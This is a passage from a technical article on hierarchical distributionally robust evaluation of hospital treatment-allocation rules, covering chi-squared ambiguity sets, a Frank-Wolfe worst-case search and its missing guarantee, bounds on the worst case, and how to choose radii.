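$$0.4+\sqrt{0.25\times0.0467}=0.508 .$$

The weights are 0.18, 0.26 and 0.56. To see what each level contributes, suppose the expected losses with no shift within days were 0.15, 0.25 and 0.20:

| | Loss with no shift within days | Weight if only days shift | Inner worst case | Weight if both shift |
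|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Day 2 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.3 | 0.26 |
| Day 3 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| Mean loss | 0.20 | | 0.40 | |
| Worst case over days | 0.220 | | 0.508 | |

Reweighting the days alone adds only 0.02 to the mean loss and puts most of the weight on day 2. Shifting the patients within days doubles the mean loss, and reweighting the days then adds another 0.108. Most of the weight is now on day 3, whose loss was unremarkable before the shift within days. A clinician who looked only at the days with the highest original losses would have missed day 3.

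### How the two radii combine

For a separable loss, one can compare the two-level set with a single ball over all the individuals. Suppose each of the k instances has n individuals. An individual's overall weight is q_j·r_ji, and

$$kn\sum_{j}\sum_{i}(q_jr_{ji})^2=k\sum_jq_j^2\Big(n\sum_ir_{ji}^2\Big)\le(1+\rho_{\text{ind}})\,k\sum_jq_j^2\le(1+\rho_\xi)(1+\rho_{\text{ind}}).$$

Subtracting 1 gives the divergence over all individuals, which is at most (1 + ρ_ξ)(1 + ρ_ind) − 1. With ρ_ξ = 0.25 and ρ_ind = 2, the bound is 1.25 × 3 − 1 = 2.75. The divergence equals the bound if the weights on the instances have divergence ρ_ξ and the shift within every instance with positive weight has divergence ρ_ind. When both radii are small, the bound is close to their sum. For example, two radii of 0.05 give a bound of 0.1025.

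The single ball of radius 2.75 contains every reweighting in the two-level set, so for a separable loss its worst case is a quickly computed upper bound on the two-level set's worst case. But the ball also contains many other reweightings. With three days of equal size, putting all the weight on one day gives a divergence of 2, so the ball allows it and leaves room for a divergence of 0.25 among that day's patients. In the two-level set, with ρ_ξ = 0.25, no day can have a weight above 0.57. A single radius can't represent a belief that the mix of days will change little while the mix of patients within them changes a lot.

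If the instances differ in size, the formula needs a different baseline. Suppose one day had 10 patients and another had 30. The two-level set starts with a weight of one half on each day, so a patient on the quiet day counts three times as much as one on the busy day. These starting weights already have a divergence of 0.33 from equal weights on all 40 patients. The bound still holds if one measures the divergence from the two-level set's own starting weights.

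The decision loss depends on whole groups, so the more relevant comparison is with a ball over the distribution of groups. Take a single instance with n recorded individuals and draw a group of n from it, once with equal weights and once with weights r_i. Because the draws are independent, the probability of a group is a product, and the sum over all possible groups factorises:

$$\sum_{i_1,\dots,i_n}\frac{(r_{i_1}\cdots r_{i_n})^2}{(1/n)^n}-1=\Big(n\sum_{i}r_i^2\Big)^n-1 .$$

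If the weights use the full radius, this equals (1 + ρ_ind)ⁿ − 1. *A Complete Characterization of Tensorizable f-divergences* (2026) studies which divergences let one calculate a product's divergence from those of its factors in this way, and notes that a rule for two factors extends to any number by induction.

The divergence of a group grows very quickly with the group's size. With ρ_ind = 0.05 and n = 40, it is 1.05⁴⁰ − 1, or about 6. Yet a radius of 0.05 allows only a modest change among individuals. A type of patient that makes up 10% of the records can rise to about 17%, so a department that expected four such patients in a group of 40 could instead expect between six and seven.

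A single ball over whole groups would need a radius of about 6 to include this change. That ball would also include the distribution that keeps only the worst 14% of all possible groups, since keeping a share s has a divergence of 1/s − 1. That distribution could contain unusual combinations of patients that no change in the community would produce. A smaller ball over groups can be too restrictive. At a radius of 0.25, it allows 40 independent patients a shift of only 0.0056 each, so the kind of patient who made up 10% could rise to just over 12%. With ρ_ind = 2, the divergence of the group is about 10¹⁹, and a ball large enough to include it would allow practically any distribution over groups.

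The two-level set avoids this by measuring the shift per individual and requiring independent draws within an instance. It allows large changes in the mix of patients, but it doesn't allow the patients on a given day to be chosen to fit one another. As a result, it also misses real coincidences that don't come from a change in the mix, such as a road accident that brings in six similar patients, unless one of the recorded days includes a similar event.

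### Hierarchical sets in robust training

Four papers from 2025 and 2026 use nested sets of a similar form, but to train models. Their upper level consists of groups instead of days, where a group is a kind of case, such as photographs of men with blond hair. Their losses are also separable, so the worst change to one case doesn't depend on the others, which makes the inner step easier.

Three of the papers build on Group DRO, which trains a model to do well on its worst group and treats the distribution within each group as fixed. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (Konti, Shen and colleagues, 2025) and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) keep the group weights completely free and add a ball within each group. The outer worst case is then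 the largest inner one, which in the three-day example would be 0.7 instead of 0.508.

Within the groups, both papers use a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. Konti and colleagues use the average distance moved. Jo and colleagues limit how far any probability can move, and measure the distance in the internal representation that the neural network computes from an image. They rejected divergences such as those in the chi-squared family because these can only reweight observed cases, while a Wasserstein ball can include unobserved ones.

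*Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (Shen, Lin and Wang, 2026) uses the same set as Jo and colleagues but learns the radii from validation data. It also subtracts a penalty for unequal group weights. The penalty is a learned constant times the squared distance between the group weights and equal weights, and this squared distance equals the chi-squared divergence divided by the number of groups.

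Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, add a third level for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of responses to a prompt, with the better one marked. The weights on groups, the prompts within each group and the preferences between responses can all shift. Jian and Yang call the set of allowed shifts within each group rectangular because the prompts and the preferences have separate limits, and they use this to nest the worst cases as above.

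| Work | Between groups or instances | Within them | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | chi-squared ball | chi-squared ball | evaluating a joint decision |
| Konti and colleagues | free weights | Wasserstein, with a penalty in place of a fixed radius | training |
| Jo and colleagues | free weights | infinite-order Wasserstein ball | training |
| Shen and colleagues | squared-distance penalty | as in Jo and colleagues, with learned radii | training |
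| Jian and Yang | total-variation ball | Wasserstein ball for prompts, limit on flipped labels for preferences | training |

Jian and Yang scale total variation by one half, so in the three-day example a radius of 0.2 would move 0.2 of the weight from the first day to the third and give a worst case of 0.5. For the preferences, the radius is the largest share of labels that can flip. The ordinary DPO loss keeps falling as the margin between the preferred response and the other one grows, however large it gets. If up to 5% of the labels can flip, the worst-case loss is smallest at a margin of log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9.

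Konti and colleagues tested their method on a census dataset of incomes, with six groups defined by race and income. They trained on data with equal numbers at each level of education and tested on the natural mix. Accuracy on the worst group was 8% for ordinary training, 3% for training against one Wasserstein ball around the pooled data, 56% for Group DRO and 61% for their nested set. They attribute the single ball's failure to the large groups, which dominate the pooled data. The gain over Group DRO is less certain, since the nested method's worst-group accuracy varied by about six points across ten trials. Their best result came with the smallest penalty they tried, 0.0001, which hardly restrains how far the cases move, so it is difficult to say what size of shift the model was trained for.

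Jo and colleagues changed the smallest group between training and testing. In photographs of celebrities, for example, none of the blond men in the training data wore glasses and all of those in the test data did, so reweighting within the group could not have produced the shift. Group DRO's accuracy on the worst group fell from 89.3% on the original data to 59.8% after this change, while the nested method reached 72.1%. On two other image datasets with similar changes, the nested method beat Group DRO by 5.9 and 2.0 points.

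Shen and colleagues repeated the comparison on the celebrity photographs and found a similar gain, from 59.2% to 72.4%. With learned radii, accuracy rose to 82.8%. But their method also trains part of the network on the validation data, and it reached 77.0% with the radii fixed at zero, so much of this improvement didn't come from the radii. Choosing one radius by trial and error gave 82.5%, and results varied by two to four points across three runs, so there is little evidence here that learning the radii beats searching for one. On a dataset of online comments, separate learned radii gave 57.4%, while allowing no shift within groups gave 57.9%.

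The three-level experiments also show unequal contributions. Jian and Yang trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and tested it on data where groups, prompts and preferences had all shifted:

| Levels used in training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary DPO) | 82.6% | 76.4% |
| Groups only | 82.1% | 76.1% |
| Prompts only | 84.4% | 79.7% |
| Preferences only | 83.2% | 76.1% |
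| All three | 85.3% | 79.9% |

Guarding against changes in the prompts gave almost all of the gain for the worst group. When only the preferences shifted, training with the prompt level alone scored 83.0% on the worst group, compared with 82.3% for training with all three levels. Training with all three gave the highest average accuracy in each of the five test settings for this model, but the gaps are small and the results don't include variation between runs.

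## Finding the worst case when the loss depends on the whole group

The inner problem of the two-level method is to find the weights on one instance's individuals that make the expected decision loss as large as possible. The formulas for a single ball can't solve it, because they need one fixed loss per individual. Suppose a department has one treatment and two patients arrive, each a random draw from three recorded patients:

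| Patient | Score | Needs treatment | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.05 | yes | 3.00 |
| b | 0.60 | no | 0.92 |
| c | 0.01 | no | 0.01 |

Cross-entropy, a common training loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true outcome. The staff treat whichever arrival has the higher score. They choose wrongly only when a and b arrive together, because b has the higher score and gets the treatment that a needed. If a arrives with c, a has the higher score, and if a doesn't arrive, nobody needs the treatment. With weights r_a, r_b and r_c, the expected regret is therefore 2·r_a·r_b.

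| Weights (a, b, c) | How they arise | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | no shift | 0.22 |
| (0.65, 0.26, 0.09) | worst for cross-entropy at ρ = 0.5 | 0.34 |
| (0.50, 0.50, 0) | worst for regret at ρ = 0.5 | 0.50 |

The search on cross-entropy puts most of the weight on patient a, who has the largest loss. But a is harmed only when b is also present, so regret would be low in a department full of patients like a. Searching on the error rate happens to give the right weights here, because a and b are the only patients the model misclassifies at a threshold of 0.5.

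No separable loss, which assigns a fixed loss to each of a, b and c, can reproduce the expected regret. The expected regret is 0 when all the weight is on a and 0 when all the weight is on b, so a separable loss would have to average 0 for every mixture of the two, but the equal mixture has an expected regret of 0.5.

### A polynomial in the weights

Let N be the number of records in an instance and n the number of people in a group. Ren and colleagues make the two equal unless the decision maker adds records, but n = 2 is easier to follow. If ℓ is the decision loss for a group, its expected value is

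$$F(r)=\sum_{i_1=1}^{N}\cdots\sum_{i_n=1}^{N} r_{i_1}r_{i_2}\cdots r_{i_n}\;\ell(i_1,\dots,i_n).$$

This is a polynomial of degree n in the weights. With eight records and groups of eight, there are 6,435 different groups if order is ignored, and a computer can check them all. With 40 records and groups of 40, there are about 5 × 10²², so the computer has to sample them.

The polynomial is also not concave. In the three-patient example, moving weight from c to a and b at equal rates raises the regret faster and faster, because a and b each add more regret when the other is common. A search that keeps going uphill can therefore end on a lower peak, whereas on a concave function it would end at the highest point.

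An exact method that is fast for every group loss is unlikely to exist, even for groups of two. Bian, Levy and colleagues (2017), in *Continuous DR-submodular Maximization*, mention a quadratic problem over weights that sum to 1 whose solution gives the stability number of a network, the size of the largest set of nodes with no links among them. Suppose a pair of different people has a loss of 1 if no link joins them, and every other pair has a loss of 0. At the largest radius, the worst-case expected loss is then 1 − 1/s, where s is the stability number, and computing s is NP-hard. In the three-patient example, the only links join c to a and c to b, so s is 2 and the worst case is 1 − 1/2.

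### Diminishing returns and the subtraction of 1

Ren and colleagues approach the problem through diminishing-returns (DR) submodularity. A function has this property if the gain from raising one coordinate by a fixed amount stays the same or shrinks as any coordinate of the starting point increases. If the function has second derivatives, all of them, including the mixed ones, must be zero or negative. *Guaranteed Non-convex Optimization* (2016) shows that such a function is concave along any direction in which no coordinate decreases, though it need not be concave in general.

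The expected regret has the opposite property. Adding 0.1 to the weight on a adds 0.2·r_b to the regret, which is more when b is common. Ren and colleagues reverse this by scaling the loss so that it never exceeds 1 and then subtracting 1 from the loss of every group. In the example, the pair a and b now has a loss of 0 and every other pair has a loss of −1. The new polynomial is

$$H(r)=2r_ar_b-(r_a+r_b+r_c)^2=-r_a^2-r_b^2-r_c^2-2r_ar_c-2r_br_c .$$

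Every coefficient is zero or negative, so every second derivative is also zero or negative when the weights are non-negative. When the weights sum to 1, the squared bracket equals 1 and H is the expected regret minus 1. The same weights therefore maximise both H and the expected regret, and adding 1 to the maximum of H gives the loss.

The argument doesn't rely on allocation. It turns any bounded group loss into a DR-submodular function, which is a reason to doubt how useful the property is. The subtraction changes the shape of the polynomial only where the weights don't sum to 1. Diminishing returns is a condition on pairs of points where one is at least as high as the other in every coordinate. Two different sets of weights that both sum to 1 never form such a pair, because raising one weight requires lowering another.

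Ren and colleagues also change variables, because the search they borrow from Bian and colleagues starts at the zero vector, which isn't a probability distribution. They work with the offset w_i = r_i − 1/N. A zero offset means equal weights, and the constraints become

$$\sum_i w_i=0,\qquad w_i\ge-\frac1N,\qquad N\sum_i w_i^2\le\rho .$$

The printed definition of this set adds 1/N to the weight instead of the offset, which must be a mistake. The weights (0.5, 0.5, 0) have offsets of about (0.17, 0.17, −0.33).

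### The Frank-Wolfe search

The Frank-Wolfe method replaces the objective with its linear approximation at the current point, finds the feasible point that maximises this approximation, and moves part of the way towards that point. It suits this problem because maximising a linear function over a chi-squared ball is the single-ball problem, which the sorting algorithm solves exactly. For each instance, the search runs as follows.

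1. Start with equal weights and choose the number of steps, T.
2. Draw many groups of n people from the current weights, with replacement. Run the fixed model and the allocation on each group, and record the loss.
3. Estimate the derivative for each person i as the average, over the sampled groups, of the loss times the number of times i appears, divided by r_i.
4. Blend this with the previous estimate to reduce noise. Ren and colleagues give the new estimate a share of 0.7.
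5. Use *gradmax* to find the distribution g in the ball that maximises the sum of each person's weight times his or her derivative.
6. Add (g_i − 1/N)/T to each weight. Return to step 2 until T steps are complete.
7. Draw new groups from the final weights and average their losses. This average is the instance's estimated worst case.

Once every instance has such a value, one more run of *gradmax*, with radius ρ_ξ, solves the outer problem.

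In the three-patient example, the derivatives at equal weights are 2/3 for a, 2/3 for b and 0 for c. At ρ = 0.5, *gradmax* returns (0.5, 0.5, 0), and it returns the same distribution at every later step. With T = 4, the search reaches the true worst case:

| Step | Weights (a, b, c) | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | 0.222 |
| 1 | (0.375, 0.375, 0.250) | 0.281 |
| 2 | (0.417, 0.417, 0.167) | 0.347 |
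| 3 | (0.458, 0.458, 0.083) | 0.420 |
| 4 | (0.500, 0.500, 0) | 0.500 |

After t steps, equal weights still make up a share 1 − t/T of the mixture, so everyone has a positive weight until the last step and the division by r_i in step 3 is never a division by zero. The final weights are the plain average of the T distributions that *gradmax* returned, so a poor choice in an early step counts as much as a good one later. This average lies in the ball because the ball is convex.

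Ren and colleagues put a minus sign before the gradient in their pseudocode. They describe *gradmax* as a routine that maximises, so the minus sign would make it find the mildest shift instead of the worst. The sign is correct for the original routine of Staib and colleagues, which minimises.

The search doesn't need the subtraction of 1 in the loss. Subtracting 1 lowers every derivative by n, and a shift common to all the derivatives doesn't affect *gradmax* because the weights sum to 1. The search therefore takes the same path either way when the derivatives are exact, but the subtraction can add a lot of noise when they are estimated from sampled groups. In the example at equal weights, one sampled group estimates the gap between a's derivative and the average of all three with a variance of 0.17 if the loss is the plain regret and 3.7 if it is the regret minus 1. The shifted loss would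 need about 22 times as many groups for the same precision. Ren and colleagues sampled 35,000 groups per step in their main experiments, and some of those groups may have been needed only to average out this kind of noise.

### Whether the 1/e guarantee applies

Ren and colleagues state that the search is guaranteed to reach at least 1/e, or about 37%, of the true worst case, citing a theorem by Bian and colleagues. The theorem requires the function to be non-negative on a whole box that runs from zero to some upper limit in each coordinate. It also requires the feasible set to be down-closed, which means that lowering any coordinate of a feasible point, though not below zero, gives another feasible point.

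The proof uses both non-negativity and down-closedness. It compares the current point with the optimum by taking the larger of the two values in each coordinate, which can produce a point outside the feasible set. Non-negativity on the box ensures that the function isn't too low there. The proof also needs the move from the current point to the combined one to be a direction the search could have chosen, which down-closedness ensures. *Non-monotone DR-submodular Maximization* (2019) likewise describes down-closedness as crucial to the earlier Frank-Wolfe analyses.

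Probability weights are not down-closed. For example, halving the weight on a in (0.5, 0.5, 0) gives weights that sum to 0.75. Using offsets doesn't solve the problem, because they sum to zero and the only offset vector with no negative entry is therefore the zero vector. The feasible set of offsets contains zero, as Ren and colleagues require, but this is far from enough for their theorem to apply.

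Enlarging the set to allow weights that sum to less than 1 can put the maximum at weights that describe no population. In the example, the objective with the 1 added back is 1 + H, and its maximum over the larger set is 1, at weights of (0, 0, 0).

The sign of H is also a problem. The maximum of H over the ball is −0.5, and 1/e times this is −0.18, so the guarantee would require a value above the maximum. Adding 1 makes the function non-negative wherever the weights sum to 1, but not everywhere on the box. At ρ = 0.5, no single weight can exceed 2/3, so the smallest box containing the ball has a corner at (2/3, 2/3, 2/3), where 1 + H is −2.1.

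Bian and colleagues suggest adding a constant if the function is negative somewhere. The ratio then applies to the loss plus the constant. If the constant is C, on top of the 1 already added back, the guarantee for the loss itself becomes

$$F(\text{found})\ \ge\ \frac{1}{e}\,F(\text{worst})-\Big(1-\frac1e\Big)C .$$

For losses between 0 and 1, the right-hand side is never positive once C exceeds about 0.58. The three-patient example needs C = 2.1, and 40 people at a radius of 0.05 would need C on the order of 10¹⁵.

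Mualem and Feldman (2022), in *Resolving the Approximability of Offline and Online Non-monotone DR-Submodular Maximization*, study general convex sets inside the box from 0 to 1, which need not be down-closed. They guarantee a ratio of ¼(1 − m), where m is the smallest value that the largest coordinate of a feasible point can take. For probability weights, m is 1/N, reached at equal weights, so the ratio for 40 people would be 0.244. They also prove that no algorithm running in less than exponential time can guarantee a higher ratio for the class as a whole, which rules out a guarantee of 1/e for general convex sets, although particular sets may be easier. Their guarantee also requires a function that is non-negative on the whole box, which 1 + H is not.

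Better ratios for down-closed sets don't help either. *Bridging the Gap Between General and Down-Closed Convex Sets in Submodular Maximization* (2024) reports 0.401 as the best known such ratio.

A missing proof wouldn't matter much if the search always did well, but it can do far worse than 1/e. Suppose a department has one cardiac place and one respiratory place, and two patients arrive. The records contain twelve patients:

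- One cardiac patient would gain 1 from the place. Another would gain nothing but has a higher score.
- Five respiratory patients would gain 0.22 each. Another five would gain nothing but have higher scores than the first five.

Patients compete only with others of their own kind. Let r_e and r_f be the weights on the two cardiac patients, and A and B the total weights on the two sets of respiratory patients. The expected regret is

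$$F=2r_er_f+0.44\,AB .$$

At equal weights this is 0.09. The derivative is 0.167 for each cardiac patient and 0.183 for each respiratory patient, because a respiratory patient has five possible rivals on the records and a cardiac patient has one. At a radius of 5, *gradmax* therefore spreads all the weight evenly over the ten respiratory patients. This widens the gap between the derivatives, so every later step also favors the respiratory patients, and the search ends at 0.11. The true worst case is 0.5, with half the weight on each cardiac patient.

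So the search finds 22% of the worst case, even with exact derivatives and however many steps it takes. With k respiratory patients of each sort and a gain just above 1/k, it finds a share of about 1/k, so no positive lower bound on that share holds for every k. The failure is less severe at smaller radii, but at a radius of 2 the search still returns 0.11, while the true worst case is at least 0.25.

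An analyst who saw 0.09 without a shift and 0.11 in the supposed worst case would conclude that a change in the department's patients would do little harm. The search missed the harm from a combination that is rare in the records but serious when it happens, which is the kind of harm worst-case evaluation is meant to find.

Mualem and Feldman analyse a version of the search with a different update. Each step moves a fixed fraction of the way from the current point to the new one, so the starting point still makes up about half of the mixture after the prescribed number of steps. *A Unified Approach for Maximizing Continuous DR-submodular Functions* (2023) uses the same kind of update for general convex sets. On the twelve patients, Mualem and Feldman's version ends at about 0.096, or 19% of the worst case. Their formula would guarantee 23%, so its requirement of non-negativity on the box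 matters in practice. Their version also returns the best point visited instead of the last, which is worth copying.

### The comparison with IPOPT

No theorem supports the search, so the evidence for it is empirical. Ren and colleagues compared it with IPOPT, a general solver for smooth optimisation problems, on groups of eight. At that size they could list every possible group and give the solver the exact polynomial. They plotted the loss their search found, as a share of IPOPT's, against the number of groups sampled per step, up to 3,000. All the curves passed 60% of IPOPT's value, and 87% of them passed 80%. Every curve rose as the number of samples increased.

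They conclude that the search does much better in practice than 1/e. The results are encouraging, but they leave room for large misses.

IPOPT is a local solver, so on a function that isn't concave, it can stop at a point that no small change improves, even if a larger change would. In the twelve-patient example, putting equal weights on the ten respiratory patients gives such a point, because moving a little weight to the cardiac patients reduces respiratory regret by more than it increases cardiac regret. If IPOPT also stopped there, the search would match its result and score 100%, although both missed 78% of the worst case. Bian and colleagues were more careful in their own tests on quadratic functions, where they compared their algorithms with a global solver.

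The shares are also hard to interpret without a baseline. In the three-patient example at a radius of 0.1, the worst-case regret is 0.33. Equal weights give 0.22, which is 67% of that, so a program that did no searching would pass the lower mark. A fairer measure is the share of the increase over equal weights that a program finds, which would be zero for that program.

Each curve also averages over many models, so a curve above 60% can include individual cases below 60%. The curves cover both separable and decision losses, and the inner problem is easier for separable losses. The main experiments used groups of 40, which are too large to write out the polynomial and make the same comparison.

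### Bounds on the true worst case

The search returns the expected loss under one set of weights inside the ball, so its value is a lower bound on the worst case, apart from sampling noise. An unacceptably high value means the decision rule has failed, whether or not other weights give a higher loss, but a low value may mean only that the search missed the harm.

The same holds for the overall result, since raising an instance's loss never lowers the outer worst case. However, the outer step gives more weight to instances whose sampled losses are high by chance. The analyst can avoid this by fixing all the weights first and then estimating the final loss from newly drawn groups.

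Running the search from more starting points can raise the lower bound. In the twelve-patient example, a search that started with most of the weight on the two cardiac patients would find the worst case. Reasonable starting points include the members of the sampled groups with the highest losses, and combinations that a clinician considers dangerous. Each result is a valid lower bound, so the largest is the one to report.

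Reassurance needs an upper bound, and the search can't supply one. A crude upper bound comes from a ball over whole groups with the radius found earlier, (1 + ρ_ind)ⁿ − 1. The single-ball formula then gives

$$F(\text{worst})\ \le\ \mu+\sqrt{\big[(1+\rho_{\text{ind}})^n-1\big]\,V},$$

where μ and V are the mean and variance of the decision loss over groups drawn with equal weights. One can estimate both from a single round of sampling. For the three patients at ρ = 0.5, the bound is 0.69 and the true value is 0.5. For groups of 40 at a radius of 0.05, a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 give a bound of about 0.35. At a radius of 2, the bound exceeds any possible loss and is useless.

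When k identical places go to the k highest scores, and the loss is the number of needy patients who could have had a place but didn't, the error rate gives another upper bound. Each unit of regret pairs a treated patient who didn't need the place with an untreated patient who did and whose score was no higher. Choose any threshold and predict need for every score at or above it. At least one member of the pair is then misclassified. The regret in a group is therefore at most the number of misclassified members, and with an error rate of e on the instance's records,

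$$F(\text{worst})\ \le\ n\left(e+\sqrt{\rho_{\text{ind}}\,e(1-e)}\right).$$

Suppose a department has ten places for 40 patients, and the classifier is wrong about 2% of them at the best threshold. At a radius of 0.05, the expected number of patients who need a place but wrongly miss out is at most 2.1 for any shift in the ball. This bound is useful only for accurate models and modest radii. For the three patients above, the bound exceeds 1, the largest possible regret.

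Tighter upper bounds require a global solver, which repeatedly divides the feasible set into parts and discards those that can't contain the maximum. For groups of two, the objective is quadratic, and Bian and colleagues used such a solver, QUADPROGIP, for quadratic problems with linear constraints. Because the ball has a curved boundary, one would enclose it in a slightly larger set with flat sides, and the maximum over that set is still an upper bound. Global solvers can take exponential time, and the objective is a polynomial whose degree rises with group size.

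If the lower and upper bounds are close, the analyst knows the worst case well enough. If they are far apart, as they often will be for large groups at large radii, the analyst should report both.

### The baseline at radius zero

In the earlier example with patients A to E, drawing the group with replacement lowered the loss at radius zero from 1 to 0.56. It can also raise the loss. Suppose three patients arrive for one place:

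| Score | Needs treatment |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | yes |
| 0.5 | no |
| 0.3 | yes |

On the recorded day, the first patient gets the place and the regret is 0. The method, however, draws three patients with replacement. In 6 of the 27 equally likely draws, the first patient is absent and the other two are both present, so the place goes to the patient who doesn't need it. The loss at radius zero is therefore 0.22, even though there is no shift and the staff made no mistake on the recorded day.

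The difference can make the worst case lower than a regret that has already occurred. Suppose the earlier patients a, b and c all arrive on the same day, when only one place is available. The staff treat b and a goes without, so the regret is 1. In three draws with replacement, the probability that a and b both appear is at most 0.75, reached at weights (0.5, 0.5, 0), whatever the radius. The method's worst case for that day is therefore 0.75, although the actual regret was 1.

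## Choosing the two radii

The same decision rule can look safe at one radius and dangerous at another, and a hospital manager cannot judge much from a number such as 0.25 alone. When each case has one fixed loss, only the two ends of the scale are obvious. The worst-case average loss is the ordinary average at radius 0 and the largest single loss at radius n − 1. Between these, by the square-root formula, a radius of 0.01 raises the average loss by at most 0.1 standard deviations, a radius of 0.25 by at most 0.5, and a radius of 1 by at most 1.

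The decision loss of a group also grows at first with the square root of the radius, but can then grow faster. In the earlier example with patients a, b and c and one treatment, the worst-case regret is about 0.22 + 0.31√ρ + 0.11ρ for radii up to 0.5. The linear term arises because a and b do more harm when both become common.

### What a given radius allows

A distribution that puts equal weight on a share s of the records, and none on the rest, has a divergence of 1/s − 1 from the full data. A ball of radius ρ therefore contains every subgroup that makes up at least 1/(1 + ρ) of the records, whether or not its members have anything in common. At ρ = 1, for example, the worst-case loss is at least as high as the average loss in any half of the records.

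The radius also sets a lower limit on the effective sample size of the weighted average, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. This is n when the weights are equal and at least n/(1 + ρ) anywhere in the ball. With 12 monthly instances and a radius of 2, the evaluation may depend on the equivalent of only four months.

For a group that already has a name, such as patients with a respiratory illness, the useful quantity is the largest share it can reach. The formula for zero-one losses gives this directly:

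| Radius | Smallest subgroup certain to be in the ball | Minimum effective size of 1,000 cases | Limit for a group now at 10% | Limit for a group now at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 952 | 17% | 3% |
| 0.25 | 80% | 800 | 25% | 6% |
| 1 | 50% | 500 | 40% | 11% |
| 2 | 33% | 333 | 52% | 15% |
| 9 | 10% | 100 | 100% | 31% |

Rare groups can grow by a much larger factor than common ones. At a radius of 0.25, a group that makes up 1% of the data can grow to about 6%, while one that makes up 50% can grow only to 75%. A clinician may find the limit reasonable for common conditions but absurd for rare ones, so it helps to show both.

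No reweighting in the ball can move the average of any variable in the records by more than √ρ times its standard deviation. If patients' ages have a standard deviation of 20 years, a radius of 0.25 lets the average age change by up to 10 years. Conversely, if another hospital publishes only its average age, and that average is 6 years higher, the divergence between the two populations is at least (6/20)², or 0.09.

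### Sampling error and real shift

To size a ball for sampling error, start from the usual upper 95% limit on a mean, which is the sample mean plus 1.645 standard errors, or ℓ̄ + 1.645√(V/n). Setting this equal to the worst-case loss ℓ̄ + √(ρV) gives

$$\rho=\frac{1.645^2}{n}\approx\frac{2.7}{n}.$$

With 1,000 independent cases, the radius is 0.0027. For a daily decision loss, n is the number of days, because patients on the same day aren't independent.

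Staib and colleagues, building on work by Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong among others, choose the radius using a stricter inequality that doesn't rely on a normal approximation. Their ρ is the natural logarithm of 1/δ, where δ is the chance that the resulting bound fails. A 5% chance of failure gives a radius of about 6/n in the scaling used here. Their music experiment used ρ = 10, which corresponds to a chance of failure of about 1 in 22,000.

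A radius for real shift doesn't shrink with n and can be far larger than one for sampling error. If winter can raise the share of respiratory patients from 20% to 30%, the radius must be at least 0.0625 to include that change. With 100,000 records, the sampling-error radius would be 0.000027, and the share could rise only to 20.2%. An analyst who copied the radius from a paper on sampling error would test the rule against almost no shift.

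The two purposes are easy to confuse because much of the theory concerns sampling error. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, point out that most existing error bounds for DRO require the radius to shrink to zero as the sample grows. In their view, this makes DRO a way to reduce overfitting and does not address large shifts.

### Starting from a group or a past change

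One way to choose a radius is to decide which group the rule must not fail. A ball of radius ρ = 1/s − 1 includes every subgroup that makes up at least a share s of the records. The radius is 4 for a subgroup with a fifth of the patients and 19 for one with a twentieth. These balls are very large because they include populations made up entirely of one such subgroup.

If an analyst can identify the group, they can compute its average loss directly or, for a group decision, resample days made up of its members. A ball is more useful when nobody knows which patients the rule serves badly. Asking how common a group could become is also often more realistic than imagining a department with no other patients. By the zero-one formula, a rise from a share e to a share t needs a radius of (t − e)²/(e(1 − e)). A rise from 5% to 10% needs a radius of 0.053, compared with 19 for a rise from 5% to 100%.

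Past changes give a firmer basis for choosing a radius. For a variable with several categories, the chi-squared divergence is the squared change in each category's share divided by its old share, summed over the categories. If the young, middle-aged and elderly made up 50%, 30% and 20% of patients last year, and 40%, 30% and 30% this year, the divergence is 0.01/0.5 + 0 + 0.01/0.2 = 0.07.

This figure covers age bands alone. If the mix of illnesses also changed within each band, the full divergence is higher, so a measurement based on a few categories gives a lower bound. Using more categories captures more of the change but also more noise. Even without a shift, a new sample of N patients in m categories has an expected divergence of (m − 1)/N from the true shares. For 200 patients in three categories that is 0.01, and for twenty categories it is 0.095, which is more than the measured change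 in age. The analyst should subtract this amount, and make a similar correction if the old shares also come from a small sample. If a category has patients now but had none last year, the divergence is infinite, and no radius can include the change.

The radius ρ_ξ can be chosen by comparing how often each kind of instance occurred in two periods. If half of last year's days had many respiratory patients and 70% of this winter's days did, the divergence is 0.2²/0.25 = 0.16. The radius ρ_ind can be chosen by comparing the individuals within similar instances. If the share of respiratory patients on those busy days rose from 30% to 40%, the divergence is 0.1²/0.21, or about 0.05. Days of the same kind need to be pooled before this comparison, because a single day with 40 patients in five categories has an expected divergence of 0.1 from chance alone.

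If there are no past measurements, experts can estimate what may change. *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Justin and colleagues, 2025) turns such estimates into an ambiguity set for training. One example is predicting homelessness from surveys, where rewording a question can change the answers without changing who becomes homeless. For each numerical feature, an expert gives a range and the probability that the change will stay within it. Doubling the range at the same probability halves the weight on changes in that feature, so the set includes larger ones. The analyst then sets the radius to −log θ, where θ is the threshold of a statistical test on the size of the change. A threshold of 1 gives a radius of zero, and 0.1 gives 2.3.

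Their method reduced average calibration error by up to 36% compared with an earlier model that treated all features as equally likely to shift. But they use a Wasserstein ball, so their radius formula and feature weights don't apply to a chi-squared ball. One can still follow their practice of asking people who know the data how much each part of it tends to change.

### Backtesting on later instances

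A backtest asks what radius would have been large enough in the past. The analyst computes the mean and variance of the losses up to some date, then finds the smallest radius whose worst-case loss matches the average loss in the following period. Suppose a department's daily decision losses had a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.80 over two years. The next six quarters went as follows:

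| Quarter | Average loss | Standard deviations above 0.50 | Smallest sufficient radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 0.48 | below | 0 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.023 |
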